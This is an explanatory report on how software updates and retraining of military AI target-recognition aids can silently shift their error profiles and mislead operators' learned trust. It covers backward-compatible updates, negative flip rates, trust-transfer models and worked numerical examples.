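# Operator trust after software updates and retraining of military AI aids

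## What an update changes and what the operator has learned

Military AI aids give an operator detections, classifications or recommendations, which the operator may or may not act on. A target-recognition aid, for example, marks the vehicles in a drone's video and labels each one as a tank, a truck or a civilian car. An operator who has used such an aid every day for several months might accept its labels when the view is clear but look for herself in haze, where she has seen it mistake trucks for launchers. Then the developer installs a new version overnight, and the screen looks the same. The new version may well be more accurate on average. But it may also be better in haze and slightly worse in clear view, in which case her habits, which were sound before the update, will lead her to check the wrong vehicles.

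Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined trust in automation since the 1980s. In the late 2010s, computer scientists took up the narrower question of what happens after an update. Most of the direct evidence comes from civilian volunteers doing simple tasks, so applying it to military operators requires some inference.

### Trust, reliance and the error profile

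Trust is the operator's belief that the aid will do its job in a given situation. Reliance is whether she accepts, checks or ignores its output. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that also depends on workload, time and the operator's confidence in her own skill. An operator may trust an aid and still leave it off because starting it takes longer than doing the job by hand, or she may accept a label she doubts because she is in a hurry. Military writing uses a similar definition of trust. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of US military research on working with intelligent machines, defines it as the human's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to carry out its tasks.

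Calibrated trust matches how reliable the aid is in each kind of situation. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the aid can do, and distrust when trust falls short. Overtrust leads people to misuse the aid, and distrust leads them to leave a good aid unused. Lee and See also describe the specificity of trust, which matters a good deal for updates. An operator who trusts the aid in clear view and doubts it in haze has more specific trust than one who thinks "it's a good system." Specificity also applies to time. Some people's trust follows changes in an aid's capability as they happen, while other people's trust follows only the long-run record. An overnight update is hard for trust to follow, because the capability changes suddenly and the screen may show no sign of it.

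Through experience, the operator builds a mental model, a working picture of when the aid is right and when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines the aid's error boundary as a function *f* that returns "true" for an input *x* when the aid's output *h(x)* is correct and "false" when it is not. The mental model is another function, *m*, which uses only the features the operator can see and returns "trust it" or "don't". When *m* returns "trust it" and *f* returns "false", the operator accepts a wrong answer. When *m* returns "don't" and *f* returns "true", she rejects a right one.

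Real aids seldom have a clear boundary between the cases they get right and the cases they get wrong. An aid will get some hazy contacts right and others wrong, with no visible difference between them. Bansal and colleagues call such a boundary stochastic. An operator can therefore hope to learn only the aid's error profile, which is the kinds of case in which a given version fails and how often it fails in each.

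To study how people learn where an AI adviser fails, the same researchers built a game. Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. A software adviser, Marvin, recommended an answer, which the worker could accept or override with a "compute" button. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing paid nothing. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so workers could not get better at spotting them and could only learn where Marvin failed.

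One worker's Marvin failed on every small circle. After a costly mistake, she learned to override Marvin on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue ones, learned to override those too, and made one more mistake on a red one before working out that colour was irrelevant. Most of her wrong decisions came before about round 45. Across the study, workers scored higher when the failures could be described briefly ("red squares") than when they needed a longer description ("red squares and small circles"), and scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased.

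The study had 25 workers in each condition, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which probably makes the learning look smoother than it was. Feedback is a larger difference between the study and military use. Marvin's users found out after every round whether they had chosen well, but an operator who identifies a vehicle and passes the report on may not learn whether she was right until days later, if ever. Her mental model therefore probably forms more slowly and is less complete. Researchers also know little about which kinds of error are hardest to learn. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier work had compared different patterns of AI error.

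### Which changes move the errors

An update is any change to a fielded aid that can alter its outputs. Its effect on the aid's error profile can range from slight to substantial.

A code fix repairs the software around the model, such as by correcting a crash or a wrong map coordinate. It usually removes one fault and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. But if engineers change how the software crops or formats data before the data reach the model, the model can start to fail where it previously worked, even though the model itself is the same. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives a medical example in which a hospital replaces its patient-record software, the same information arrives in a different format, and a diagnostic model's performance drops.

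A threshold change affects the aid's errors in a known direction. A detection model gives each contact a score, and the aid reports a target when the score is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold can change a "no target" report to "target" but never the reverse, so the aid misses fewer targets and raises more false alarms. Because the direction is known, a single sentence could prepare an operator for the change.

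Retraining fits the model again, usually on newer data, and it is hard to predict from the change where the new errors will occur. Hatherley reports that adding data can lower a model's overall accuracy, or its accuracy on the group of cases it already handled worst, and that merely presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Copies of one system can also diverge if each site retrains its own. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters identical symptoms at two hospitals and gets two different diagnoses from nominally the same product. An operator who moves between units could have the same problem if units retrained locally. Users often cannot say why the new version answers differently from the old one, and Hatherley calls this update opacity.

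A model swap replaces the model with a different one, often from another developer, while the operator's screen stays the same. If the two models share neither design nor training data, the old model's error profile is a poor guide to the new one's.

Aids that run on large language models can change in further ways. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) sort 48 techniques for changing a model after its training in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*. Several of these techniques leave the model's weights untouched and alter the prompt or the documents that the model draws on. They exclude rules that act on the output afterwards, though they grant that regulators may care about those too. A new threshold would most likely be one of the excluded rules, and a unit that logged only changes to the model would miss it.

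An interface change is not strictly an update, because the aid's outputs stay the same, but it can still change the errors that the operator and aid make together. If a redesign hides the confidence figure that an operator used to choose which contacts to check, the aid makes the same mistakes as before, but she catches fewer of them.

### Why developers retrain fielded models

Developers could spare operators most of this by not updating the model. They update it because of drift, the drop in performance that occurs as real-world conditions become less like the model's training data.

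Afdideh and colleagues distinguish covariate shift from concept drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when a unit moves from desert to forest and the aid has to process backgrounds that were rare in its earlier data. In concept drift, the right answer changes. If an enemy starts to mount launchers on civilian lorries, a picture that was once correctly labelled "lorry" now needs a different label. Monitoring software can often detect covariate shift from the inputs alone. Correcting concept drift generally requires newly labelled examples, which are expensive, and presumably more so in war, because someone has to establish what the vehicle in the picture really was.

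A classifier's performance can deteriorate when conditions change, even if nobody is trying to fool it. *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020) describes this happening with fixed wildlife cameras as vegetation changed, rocks and buckets shifted, and new objects appeared. The designers wrote a procedure that compares each site's current background with the training images and starts retraining when they differ too much. A replacement camera or a new data format can also affect a target-recognition aid in the way the new records software affected Hatherley's diagnostic model.

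An enemy makes matters worse by reacting to the aid. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) treats this as a distinct type of drift, called adversarial drift. Only the hostile cases change, and they always change to defeat the deployed classifier, based on what the adversary has learned about it. If the other side discovers that an aid misses vehicles under a certain netting, it will put that netting on its vehicles. The work concerns classifiers in general, but the description fits a battlefield closely. Konaev and colleagues wrote in 2021 that machine-learning systems that did well in stable test conditions could not yet handle novel ones reliably, and that military settings are adversarial by nature. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, adds that accuracy figures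 are valid for operations only if the training data are representative.

Drift also means that keeping an old version is not a safe alternative. An operator's mental model can become outdated without an update because the enemy or the season has changed. Retraining is meant to correct for drift, but it can do damage, depending on the data used. Refitting the model on the whole archive protects its existing abilities. Using only recent data adapts it faster but raises the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns from new examples. Retraining only on a season of hazy imagery, for example, could make the model more accurate in haze but less accurate in clear conditions.

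Most of the schemes that Hatherley describes install updates as separate events, so the operator at least has a date on which she can ask what changed. She has no such date under continuous updating, because new data flow back into the model all the time.

### An invented example with 1,000 contacts

Bansal and colleagues introduced the update problem with a doctor and a piece of software that predicts which patients will return to hospital. In Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, the software is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time and errs on elderly patients. She knows nothing of the new errors and may act on them. (The authors' measure for such cases, the compatibility score, is the share of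 cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.)

The following example, with invented numbers, does the same for the target-recognition aid. Of 1,000 contacts, 700 are in clear view and 300 in haze. Version 1 correctly labels 693 of the clear contacts and 207 of the hazy ones, for a total of 900, or 90%. Version 2, the retrained aid, correctly labels 650 clear and 290 hazy contacts, for a total of 940, or 94%. The operator accepts the aid's label in clear view and checks by hand in haze. Her hand checks are right 95% of the time in either condition.

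| Version and rule | Right in clear view | Right in haze | Team total | Hand checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, check in haze | 693 | 285 | 978 | 300 |
| Version 2, check in haze (old rule) | 650 | 285 | 935 | 300 |
| Version 2, check in clear view (rule reversed) | 665 | 290 | 955 | 700 |
| Version 2, accept everything | 650 | 290 | 940 | 0 |

With version 1, the team gets more contacts right than the aid alone (900) or the operator if she checked everything herself (950). After the update, the aid gets 40 more contacts right, but the team gets 43 fewer. The team's 43 additional errors are all on clear-view contacts, where the operator still accepts the aid's answer. The aid gets 83 more contacts right in haze, but this does not help the team because she does not use its answers there.

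Her old distrust now wastes effort as well. She checks 300 hazy contacts by hand and gets 285 right. If she had accepted the aid's labels, 290 would have been right.

Reversing the rule brings the total only to 955, which is still 23 short of the total before the update, and it takes 700 checks instead of 300. At half a minute per check, that is nearly six hours of checking per 1,000 contacts instead of two and a half. The improvement is limited because version 2 fails on only about 7% of clear contacts, and a person who is wrong 5% of the time can improve little on that. Human checks helped more with version 1, which failed on 31% of hazy contacts. By the same logic, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) advises that an aid should be most accurate on the cases where its user is most likely to accept its recommendation.

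The numbers in this example were chosen to make a point, and a different split could change the result. If version 2 had got 698 clear and 242 hazy contacts right, its accuracy would still be 94%, but the team would have got 983 right under the old rule. An operator who hears only "94%" can't tell which of the two aids she has.

Much also depends on whether she can recognise the new errors. Suppose instead that all 50 of version 2's clear-view mistakes fell among 100 white vehicles. An operator who knew this could check those 100, accept everything else and get 985 right, more than with version 1 and with a third of the work. The loss in the table arises partly because the errors moved without her knowledge, and partly because, in the main version of the example, she cannot describe where they now occur more precisely than "clear view".

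The operator may be slow to notice the change. Before the update one clear-view label in a hundred was wrong, and afterwards one in fourteen is. Even if she learned the truth about every contact immediately, she would have nearly a one-in-four chance of seeing 20 clear-view contacts in a row without an error. In practice she learns less than that, because she has stopped checking clear-view labels. Hatherley warns of safety risks both immediately after an update and while users realign their mental models, but expects team performance eventually to return to its earlier level. In the example it does not fully recover, since an operator who relearns perfectly, with only clear view and haze to go by, ends at 955, below the earlier level.

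## Why trust formed on one version is applied to the next

When an update changes the label given to a familiar kind of contact, the operator could in principle work out why and adjust her rule. Hatherley argues that people in her position often cannot, for a reason beyond the usual complaint that machine-learning models are black boxes. If she can't work out a new rule, she will probably keep using the old one.

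### What update opacity adds to ordinary opacity

A large image classifier is already opaque in two ways. Training opacity means even experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters. Inference opacity means they cannot say why, in general, the model gives output *y* for input *x*, because nobody can hold millions of parameters in mind. Hatherley defines update opacity as a subtype of inference opacity in which experts cannot, on inspection, say why the current version gives *y* for input *x* when a previous version gave a different output, *z*.

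Inference opacity concerns how one version reaches its output, while update opacity concerns why two versions differ, so a tool can reduce the first without reducing the second. Suppose the new version labels a vehicle under netting "launcher", and a heat map shows that the vehicle's long rear deck influenced the label most. The operator still doesn't know why the old version labelled such vehicles "lorry". It may have missed the deck, in which case the update fixed an error, or the new version may give the deck too much weight, in which case the update introduced one.

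With version 1 she weighed the aid's label only against her own judgement, but now she also has to weigh it against her memory of how version 1 labelled the same kind of vehicle. Hatherley points out that the newest version's output is not guaranteed to be better. He expects some users to defer to it anyway, either from mental exhaustion or because they assume the latest version must be an improvement. He is a philosopher writing mainly about doctors, and he did not test this prediction.

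Human advice can also change without explanation. Doctors follow clinical guidelines that committees revise for reasons the doctors may never learn, and soldiers do much the same with recognition guides. Hatherley accepts that such changes do harm, and cites the confusion and distrust among health workers when guidance on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But he thinks the problem is worse with machine learning, for three reasons. A colleague can answer questions about a change of mind, a small update can alter a model's outputs more drastically than new information usually alters an expert's judgement, and a model affects far more decisions than one expert does. The first reason is weaker in a military headquarters than in a hospital, because an operator often receives a colleague's assessment as a line of text from someone she can't reach. The third is stronger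 there, because one release can go to every unit that has the aid.

### Copies that differ between units

Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, distinguish diachronic evolution, in which one system changes over time, from synchronic variation, in which copies in use at the same time differ from each other. Retraining produces synchronic variation when each site retrains its own copy, as in Hatherley's example of the doctor at two hospitals. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, also include differences in update schedules and in how each site sets the system up under synchronic variation.

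In armed forces, differences between versions probably come more often from update schedules than from local retraining. A unit with a good network link might install version 2 in the week of its release, while a ship at sea or a company keeping radio silence stays on version 1 for months. If both units see the same column of vehicles, headquarters may receive one report of launchers and one of lorries from what looks like a single product. Staff who don't know that the versions differ will look for the explanation in the weather, the viewing angle or the operators.

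Matching reports can also mislead, because two copies of the same version tend to fail on the same pictures. A second report that agrees with the first therefore adds less evidence than it appears to. Errors from different versions are closer to independent, though not very close if the versions share most of their training data. Staff who combine reports need to know which version produced each one, whether or not the reports agree.

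Operators also pass their rules on to each other. An operator on version 1 may be right to check the aid in haze, but that is poor advice for a colleague whose version 2 has improved in haze. An operator who moves to another unit takes her rules with her, so she can apply trust formed on one version to another without ever having installed an update. Releasing a single version to every unit at once would prevent this, but would also rule out retraining on local terrain. These consequences for military units are an extrapolation, since both papers discuss the distinction mainly in relation to medicine.

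### Three ways to lose track of a change

Ferrario and Hatherley require less for understanding an update than Hatherley's original wording suggests. On their reading, a user can "say why" an output changed if she can identify the basis of the difference, communicate it and act on it, even without a full causal account. An operator would only need to know that the new version is "better in haze, worse on white vehicles." They describe three ways she may fail to learn even that.

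First, usable information about the change may not exist. The developer may have kept no proper log of it, or may not have preserved the old version, so nobody can run both versions on the same pictures.

Second, the information may exist but be out of the operator's reach. It may be deep in technical documentation, held in another part of the organisation, or impossible to get in the time she has. Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a clinician who could in principle read the update documentation but has no realistic chance of doing so during acute care. An operator with a contact on her screen has the same problem, and the test results may also be on a contractor's network where she has no account.

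Third, the operator may have the information but be unable to use it because it is too detailed, abstract or technical. For example, she can't tell which vehicles to check from an accurate note that average precision rose from 0.81 to 0.84.

These failures need different remedies. A developer who responds to complaints about missing information by publishing every test result will fix the first problem but may well make the third worse. Information alone may not be enough either, because, as Ferrario and Hatherley observe, organisational constraints can stop users from seeking a second opinion or reporting their doubts to superiors. An operator who knows that the new version confuses white lorries with launchers gains little from this if her procedure allows only ten seconds per contact.

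### Which layers of trust survive an update

An operator who cannot find out what changed has to rely on what she already believes about the aid. *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviewed 127 studies of people working with automated systems and found that trust varies in three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to rely on machines, situational trust depends on the task and its setting, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak et al., 2017) attributes dispositional trust to personal factors such as age and culture, and situational trust to factors outside the person, including the type of task.

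When considering updates, it helps to divide learned trust into trust based on what the operator has heard about the aid and trust based on what she has seen it do. *The Effects of Past Experience on Trust in Repeated Human-Agent Teamwork* (Hafızoğlu and Sen, 2018) also treats reputation and past experience as separate influences.

A new version leaves the operator's disposition to trust as it was, and it should, because this layer is about her and not the aid. Disposition can make a considerable difference. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults worked with a simulated AI assistant. Before seeing any of its answers, people rated its accuracy about 8 points higher out of 100 for each extra point they scored on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation. The situational layer mostly stays the same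 too, because haze, fatigue and workload are the same the day after an update as the day before.

An aid's reputation stays with its name after an update. The unit's opinions of the aid and the instructors' comments during the operator's training came from earlier versions, but people rarely attach a version number to such opinions. Her direct experience is the layer of trust that the update can make obsolete, because her record of the aid's successes and failures belongs to a version that no longer runs. Her specific rules, such as checking the aid's output in haze, also belong to this layer. Installing the update doesn't erase those rules from her memory, and *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes how expectations built up over repeated use can go on guiding reliance.

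Experience with one system can affect trust in another, even when people know the two are different. Hafızoğlu and Sen hired workers on Mechanical Turk to play a game in which a person and a software partner had to transcribe a set number of words between them. Each player decided how many words to do without knowing the other's choice. Every word cost money, and the two split a reward only if they reached the target together. A trustworthy partner did half the words and added more after a failure, while an untrustworthy one was programmed to do less than its share. When the workers then played with other partners, good experience with one partner raised their initial trust in the next, and bad experience lowered it.

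If trust carries over between partners whom players know to be different, operators will presumably carry over at least as much to an updated aid that keeps its name and screen. They would carry over distrust too, so a bad first month with version 1 would lead them to ignore version 2 where it is now good. The game was short and played for small amounts of money. It also concerned whether a partner would do its share, which is quite different from whether a classifier is right about a vehicle.

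### A formal model of trust transfer

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, measured how trust moves from one task to another and modeled it. Their 32 volunteers, recruited on a university campus, watched a real robot do household jobs and a simulated car drive and park. In each setting, the volunteers first sorted twelve tasks by type and difficulty. They rated their trust in the machine on three of the tasks, from 1 to 7, then watched it attempt two others and either succeed at both or fail at both. They then rated their trust on the original three again.

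Trust transferred most between similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, volunteers' trust in the task they had watched differed by 0.28 points on average from their trust in another task of the same type. The gap was 1.78 points for a task of a different type. Demonstrations still changed trust in the different type of task, but by less.

Seeing the machine succeed at a hard task also led people to trust it with easier ones, but success at an easy task did little to raise their trust in it for harder ones. This is a sensible way to judge people, but it could mislead operators of a retrained aid. An operator who sees version 2 get hazy contacts right may conclude that it is at least as good in clear view, even though it has become worse there.

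The simplest form of the model treats trust as a function that gives every task *x* a number between 0 and 1. It works in four steps:

1. The person starts with a hidden score for each task, which is high where she expects success, and with some uncertainty about that score. Her sense of which tasks are difficult enters here.
2. Every pair of tasks has a similarity, *k(x, x′) = exp(−d²)*, where *d* is the distance between the two tasks as she perceives them. Similarity is 1 for tasks she sees as identical and falls towards 0 as they grow apart.
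3. When she sees the machine succeed or fail at a task, Bayes' rule moves the score for that task. A first observation also moves the score of every other task by the same amount multiplied by its similarity to the observed one. As observations accumulate, her score for any task becomes a weighted sum over everything she has seen, and similar tasks weigh more.
4. The model converts the score into trust with the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The more uncertain the score, the closer trust stays to one half.

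Soh and colleagues tested several forms of the model on volunteers whose data they had held back. In the household setting, the best form's predictions of people's trust were off by an average of 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.182 for a model that kept a single trust figure for all tasks. The best form added a small neural network to the Bayesian update, and the researchers concluded that human trust is not purely Bayesian. The improvement is modest and rests on young volunteers' ratings after two demonstrations with nothing at stake. The model is more useful for seeing what trust transfer depends on than for predicting how much trust a trained operator will transfer.

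The researchers left open whether trust would transfer to "a new, but similar robot", which is close to the situation after an update. Their model extends easily to this situation if each case is described by both the kind of picture and the version of the aid. The similarity between two cases is then the similarity of the pictures multiplied by the similarity of the versions. The table shows the result for clear-view pictures. It assumes that long use has fixed the operator's score for version 1 on these pictures at 2, that her initial uncertainty and the noise in the aid's results both have a variance of 1, and that she has not yet seen version 2 at work.

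| Judged similarity of the two versions | Her trust in version 2 in clear view |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0 (a full reset) | 50% |

An operator who thinks the two versions are nearly alike starts out trusting the new one almost as much as the old one, before version 2 has labelled anything. Her distrust of the aid in haze carries over for the same reason.

How much trust carries over depends on how similar the operator judges the two versions to be, and she can only go by what she can see. If the name, icons and layout stay the same, she will judge the versions to be nearly identical. Developers have good reason to keep these features the same, because a new layout requires more training and causes mistakes. But the screen doesn't show how similar the underlying models are.

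Soh and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in their own software, which measured the similarity of tasks from the wording of their descriptions. Given data in which a robot successfully navigated around obstacles, the software predicted that a person's trust in the robot to "navigate to the moon" would be 0.83 out of 1, because the wording resembled that of tasks the robot had done. This software fault tells us little about people, but an operator who relies on a product's name is using a similar kind of cue.

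A shared name is weak evidence that two models behave alike. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of openly released chat models, found that scores on trust benchmarks shifted by 8 percentage points on average between releases in the same model line. The audit covered only eight such transitions and included no target-recognition models.

The operator's sense of which pictures are alike may be no better a guide. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) showed people the answer to one question and asked whether the same source would get another question right, without telling them whether the source was a person or an AI. Their confidence followed the actual results fairly well when the source was human and less clearly when it was a language model. Two clear-view pictures that look equally easy to an operator may likewise differ in difficulty for a classifier.

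Biswas and colleagues roughly estimated how much belief in an assistant people carry from one task to the next. Their volunteers used the same assistant for three tasks, and it was scripted to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. A belief in its accuracy that was 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a belief about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Volunteers also adjusted their beliefs to what they saw at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. The carryover affected behaviour, since those who believed more strongly in the assistant were more likely to let it answer for them.

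That experiment changed the task and kept the same assistant, whereas an update changes the aid, usually with no visible sign, while the task stays the same. The similarity model suggests that more than three points in ten would carry over after an update, though the experiment does not test this.

### Whether carryover is rational

Biswas and colleagues took a complete reset between tasks as their rational benchmark, which is too strict for updates. A new version usually shares much of its design and training data with the old one, so the old version's record is evidence about the new one, and a Bayesian would carry some of it over. Developers also test before they release, and presumably most updates raise average accuracy. An operator who went back to checking everything after each update would lose useful knowledge, and with monthly releases she might never finish relearning when to trust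 the aid.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a paper on interfaces for AI systems that learn from user feedback, cites earlier findings that users often assume by default that an update is an improvement, and often keep their trust when it has made performance worse.

This defence is flawed because it is based on average performance, and the operator does not rely on the aid equally in every case. As in the 1,000-contact example, a large gain on the cases she checks can hide a loss on those she accepts unchecked.

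The operator accepts the aid's labels in clear view because version 1 was right there 99 times in 100, so those cases have little room to improve. An update can correct at most one error in every 100 of these labels, but it could make any of the other 99 wrong. Most of any gain in average accuracy therefore has to come from cases where she wasn't using the aid's answer. So even if most updates improve the aid overall, that can be a poor guide for an operator who has learned to rely on it selectively.

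Her own experience of updates won't correct this. She checks the aid in haze, so she will notice when it starts to agree with her there, but she will miss most of its new errors when the view is clear. After several such updates she would have seen much improvement and hardly any harm, and she would trust the next one more, for reasons that seem sound to her.

Some carryover of trust is still justified. How much depends on whether the new version is as accurate as the old one on the kinds of case where the operator accepts the aid's output. She can't tell this from the screen or from a higher average accuracy, but a developer who tested both versions on the same labelled pictures could. Trusting the new version as she did the old may therefore be reasonable given what she knows, but the team may still miss contacts that the developer's test results could have helped it catch.

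## New errors after retraining

Before release, a developer who has kept the old version can run both versions on the same labelled cases and look for negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. This comparison can be done without operators, and researchers have made it many times, mostly on civilian data such as photographs and exam questions.

### Compatible updates and how to score them

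In software engineering, a new component is backward compatible if older software still works with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to the user's mental model. They call an update locally compatible with a mental model *m* when, for every input *x*:

*m(x)* = "trust it" and *h₁(x)* is right ⇒ *h₂(x)* is right

Here *h₁* is the old version and *h₂* the new one. The condition requires the new version to be right wherever the user trusts the aid and the old version was right. The new version can still meet the condition if it fails on cases that the user checks by hand or repeats the old version's mistakes.

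A developer with many users can rarely know each one's mental model. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a globally compatible update, which drops *m* and requires the new version to be right on every case that the old version got right. Such an update is compatible with any user's mental model. Since this is hard to achieve in practice, they measure how close an update comes with the compatibility score, which as a formula is:

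*C(h₁, h₂)* = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

Computer-vision researchers introduced a related measure, the negative flip rate, in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020):

*NFR* = cases that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all cases

The 1,000-contact example gives only totals, so calculating either figure requires an assumption about individual contacts. Suppose version 2 repeats the 7 errors version 1 made in clear view and makes no new errors in haze.

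| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 857 | 43 |
| Version 1 wrong | 83 | 17 |

The retrained model mislabels 43 contacts that the old model labeled correctly. These negative flips make up 4.3% of all cases. The retrained model is still correct on 857 of the 900 contacts the old model got right, which gives a compatibility score of 95.2%. It also corrects 83 of the old model's errors, for a net gain of 40 correct labels.

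This assumption gives the fewest negative flips that the totals for clear view and haze allow. If all 60 of version 2's errors fell on contacts that version 1 had labelled correctly, the score would be 840/900, or 93.3%. The accuracy figures alone, 90% and 94%, allow any number of negative flips from 0 to 60. The maximum is 60 because every negative flip is an error by the new version. An accurate new version therefore limits the number of negative flips, but 60 could still do a lot of harm if they all fell where the operator had stopped checking.

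Some researchers use "negative flip rate" to mean the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version gets wrong, which is 1 minus the compatibility score. In the example, that share is 43/900, or 4.8%. When the old version is accurate, this rate is close to the share of all cases that go from correct to wrong. The gap widens as the old version's accuracy falls.

### Why retraining moves errors even on similar data

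Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the correct labels. The loss calculation does not include the old version's answers, so, as Bansal and colleagues point out, ordinary training does not favor a new model that is right on the same cases as the old one.

Many models usually fit the same data about equally well. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) compares the cases where such models disagree with those where an update changes the answer. If a hazy picture gives about as much evidence for a lorry as for a launcher, one good model may label it "lorry" and an equally good model may label it "launcher".

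Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how much a model's predictions change when it is retrained on a different sample of the same data. They used nine chemistry datasets to train small neural networks to predict a property of a molecule, such as whether it is toxic. They drew ten random resamples of the same size from each training set, allowing repeats, so any two resamples shared about 40% of the original molecules. They then trained one network on each resample and compared the networks in pairs.

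The accuracy of two such networks differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset, but they gave different labels to between 8.0% and 21.8% of the test molecules. On one drug-discovery dataset, average accuracy differed by 1.8 points and the networks disagreed on 16.1% of labels. When there are only two possible labels, each disagreement means one network is right and the other is wrong. Replacing one of these networks with another would therefore change about 8% of cases from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right.

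The training sets had 304 to 4,658 molecules, far fewer examples than a large image classifier is trained on. More data did not clearly help within that range, since 15.2% of labels changed with the largest set and 16.8% with the smallest. Large datasets do not remove the problem either. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) attributes differences between runs to randomness in training, and finds that the models' probabilities differ noticeably as well as their final labels, so the changes are not limited to cases where two labels were almost equally likely.

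Adding categories can cause new errors for another reason. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, explain it through the margin, which is the model's score for the correct category minus its highest score for any other. A new category competes with the old ones and tends to shrink their margins, so a small change in the model can then make it mislabel something it used to label correctly. In their demonstration with a small set of images, adding "dog" interfered with what the model had learned about "cat". An army that adds a new launcher to its aid's list of vehicles should expect similar errors with lorries that look like the launcher.

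### Retraining with a penalty for new errors

Bansal and colleagues first measured the compatibility of ordinary retraining on three prediction tasks: whether a convict will commit another crime, a borrower will default on a loan, or a patient will die in hospital. For each task, they trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000. They did this with both logistic regression (a simple statistical model) and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

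The table gives performance as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Type of model | Old model | New model | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
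| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

All six new models performed better than the old ones, but each failed on at least 24% of the cases the old model had got right. The worst, a logistic regression model for hospital deaths, failed on 60% of them, more than random guessing would. The area under the curve measures only how well a model ranks cases by risk, so some of these errors may come from a change in the cutoff between "yes" and "no". Few fielded aids will get 25 times as much training data in one update, as these models did, so ordinary retraining would probably cause fewer new errors.

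To raise the score, Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance, to the training loss:

1. The developer calculates the usual loss *L* for each training case. It is small when the new model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it gives it a low one.
2. The developer looks up whether the old model got the case right. If it did, the dissonance *D* equals *L*. If it did not, *D* is zero.
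3. Training then minimises *L + λD*, where *λ* is a weight that the developer chooses.

A case the old model got right counts *1 + λ* times in the loss, and every other case counts once. If the new model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, its loss is about 0.51. With *λ* set to 2, that loss rises to 1.53 if the old model got the case right and stays at 0.51 if it did not. Retraining therefore puts more weight on keeping the old model's successes than on fixing its failures.

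The researchers also tried two penalties for departing from the old model's probabilities, one applied to every case and the other only where the old model was right. Both worked less well. They pushed the new model to copy the confidence of the less accurate old model, and the penalty applied to every case also rewarded it for copying mistakes.

They then raised *λ* in steps and plotted performance against compatibility. The table gives the starting figures for the logistic regression models, with *λ* at zero. On all three tasks the curve was generally fairly flat over its first half, so developers could gain compatibility while losing little performance. Over the second half, further gains in compatibility clearly reduced performance. In Microsoft's summary *Creating better AI partners* (2019), members of the same team say that when this loss becomes too great to justify, developers will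 need to explain to users how the model has changed.

Ricci and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in image classification. Their old model had learned 500 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and a new model of the same size learned all 1,000. With ordinary training, 9.15% of test photographs from the original categories were negative flips, and the new model's error rate over all 1,000 categories was 32.88%. A training adjustment that protected the margins of the old categories cut negative flips to 7.71% but raised the overall error rate to 34.13%. When they also trained the model to match the correct answers of the old model and a separately trained new one, negative flips fell to 6.09% and the overall error rate to 32.76%. This combination avoided the loss of overall accuracy but required the developer to train an extra model.

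Prastalo and Jablonka averaged the predictions of several networks, each trained on its own resample, and cut the share of changed labels by 40% to 54% without losing accuracy. Averaging networks trained on the same resample did not reliably help. The method multiplies the computation needed to train and run the aid, which could be a problem for an aid that runs on a small drone.

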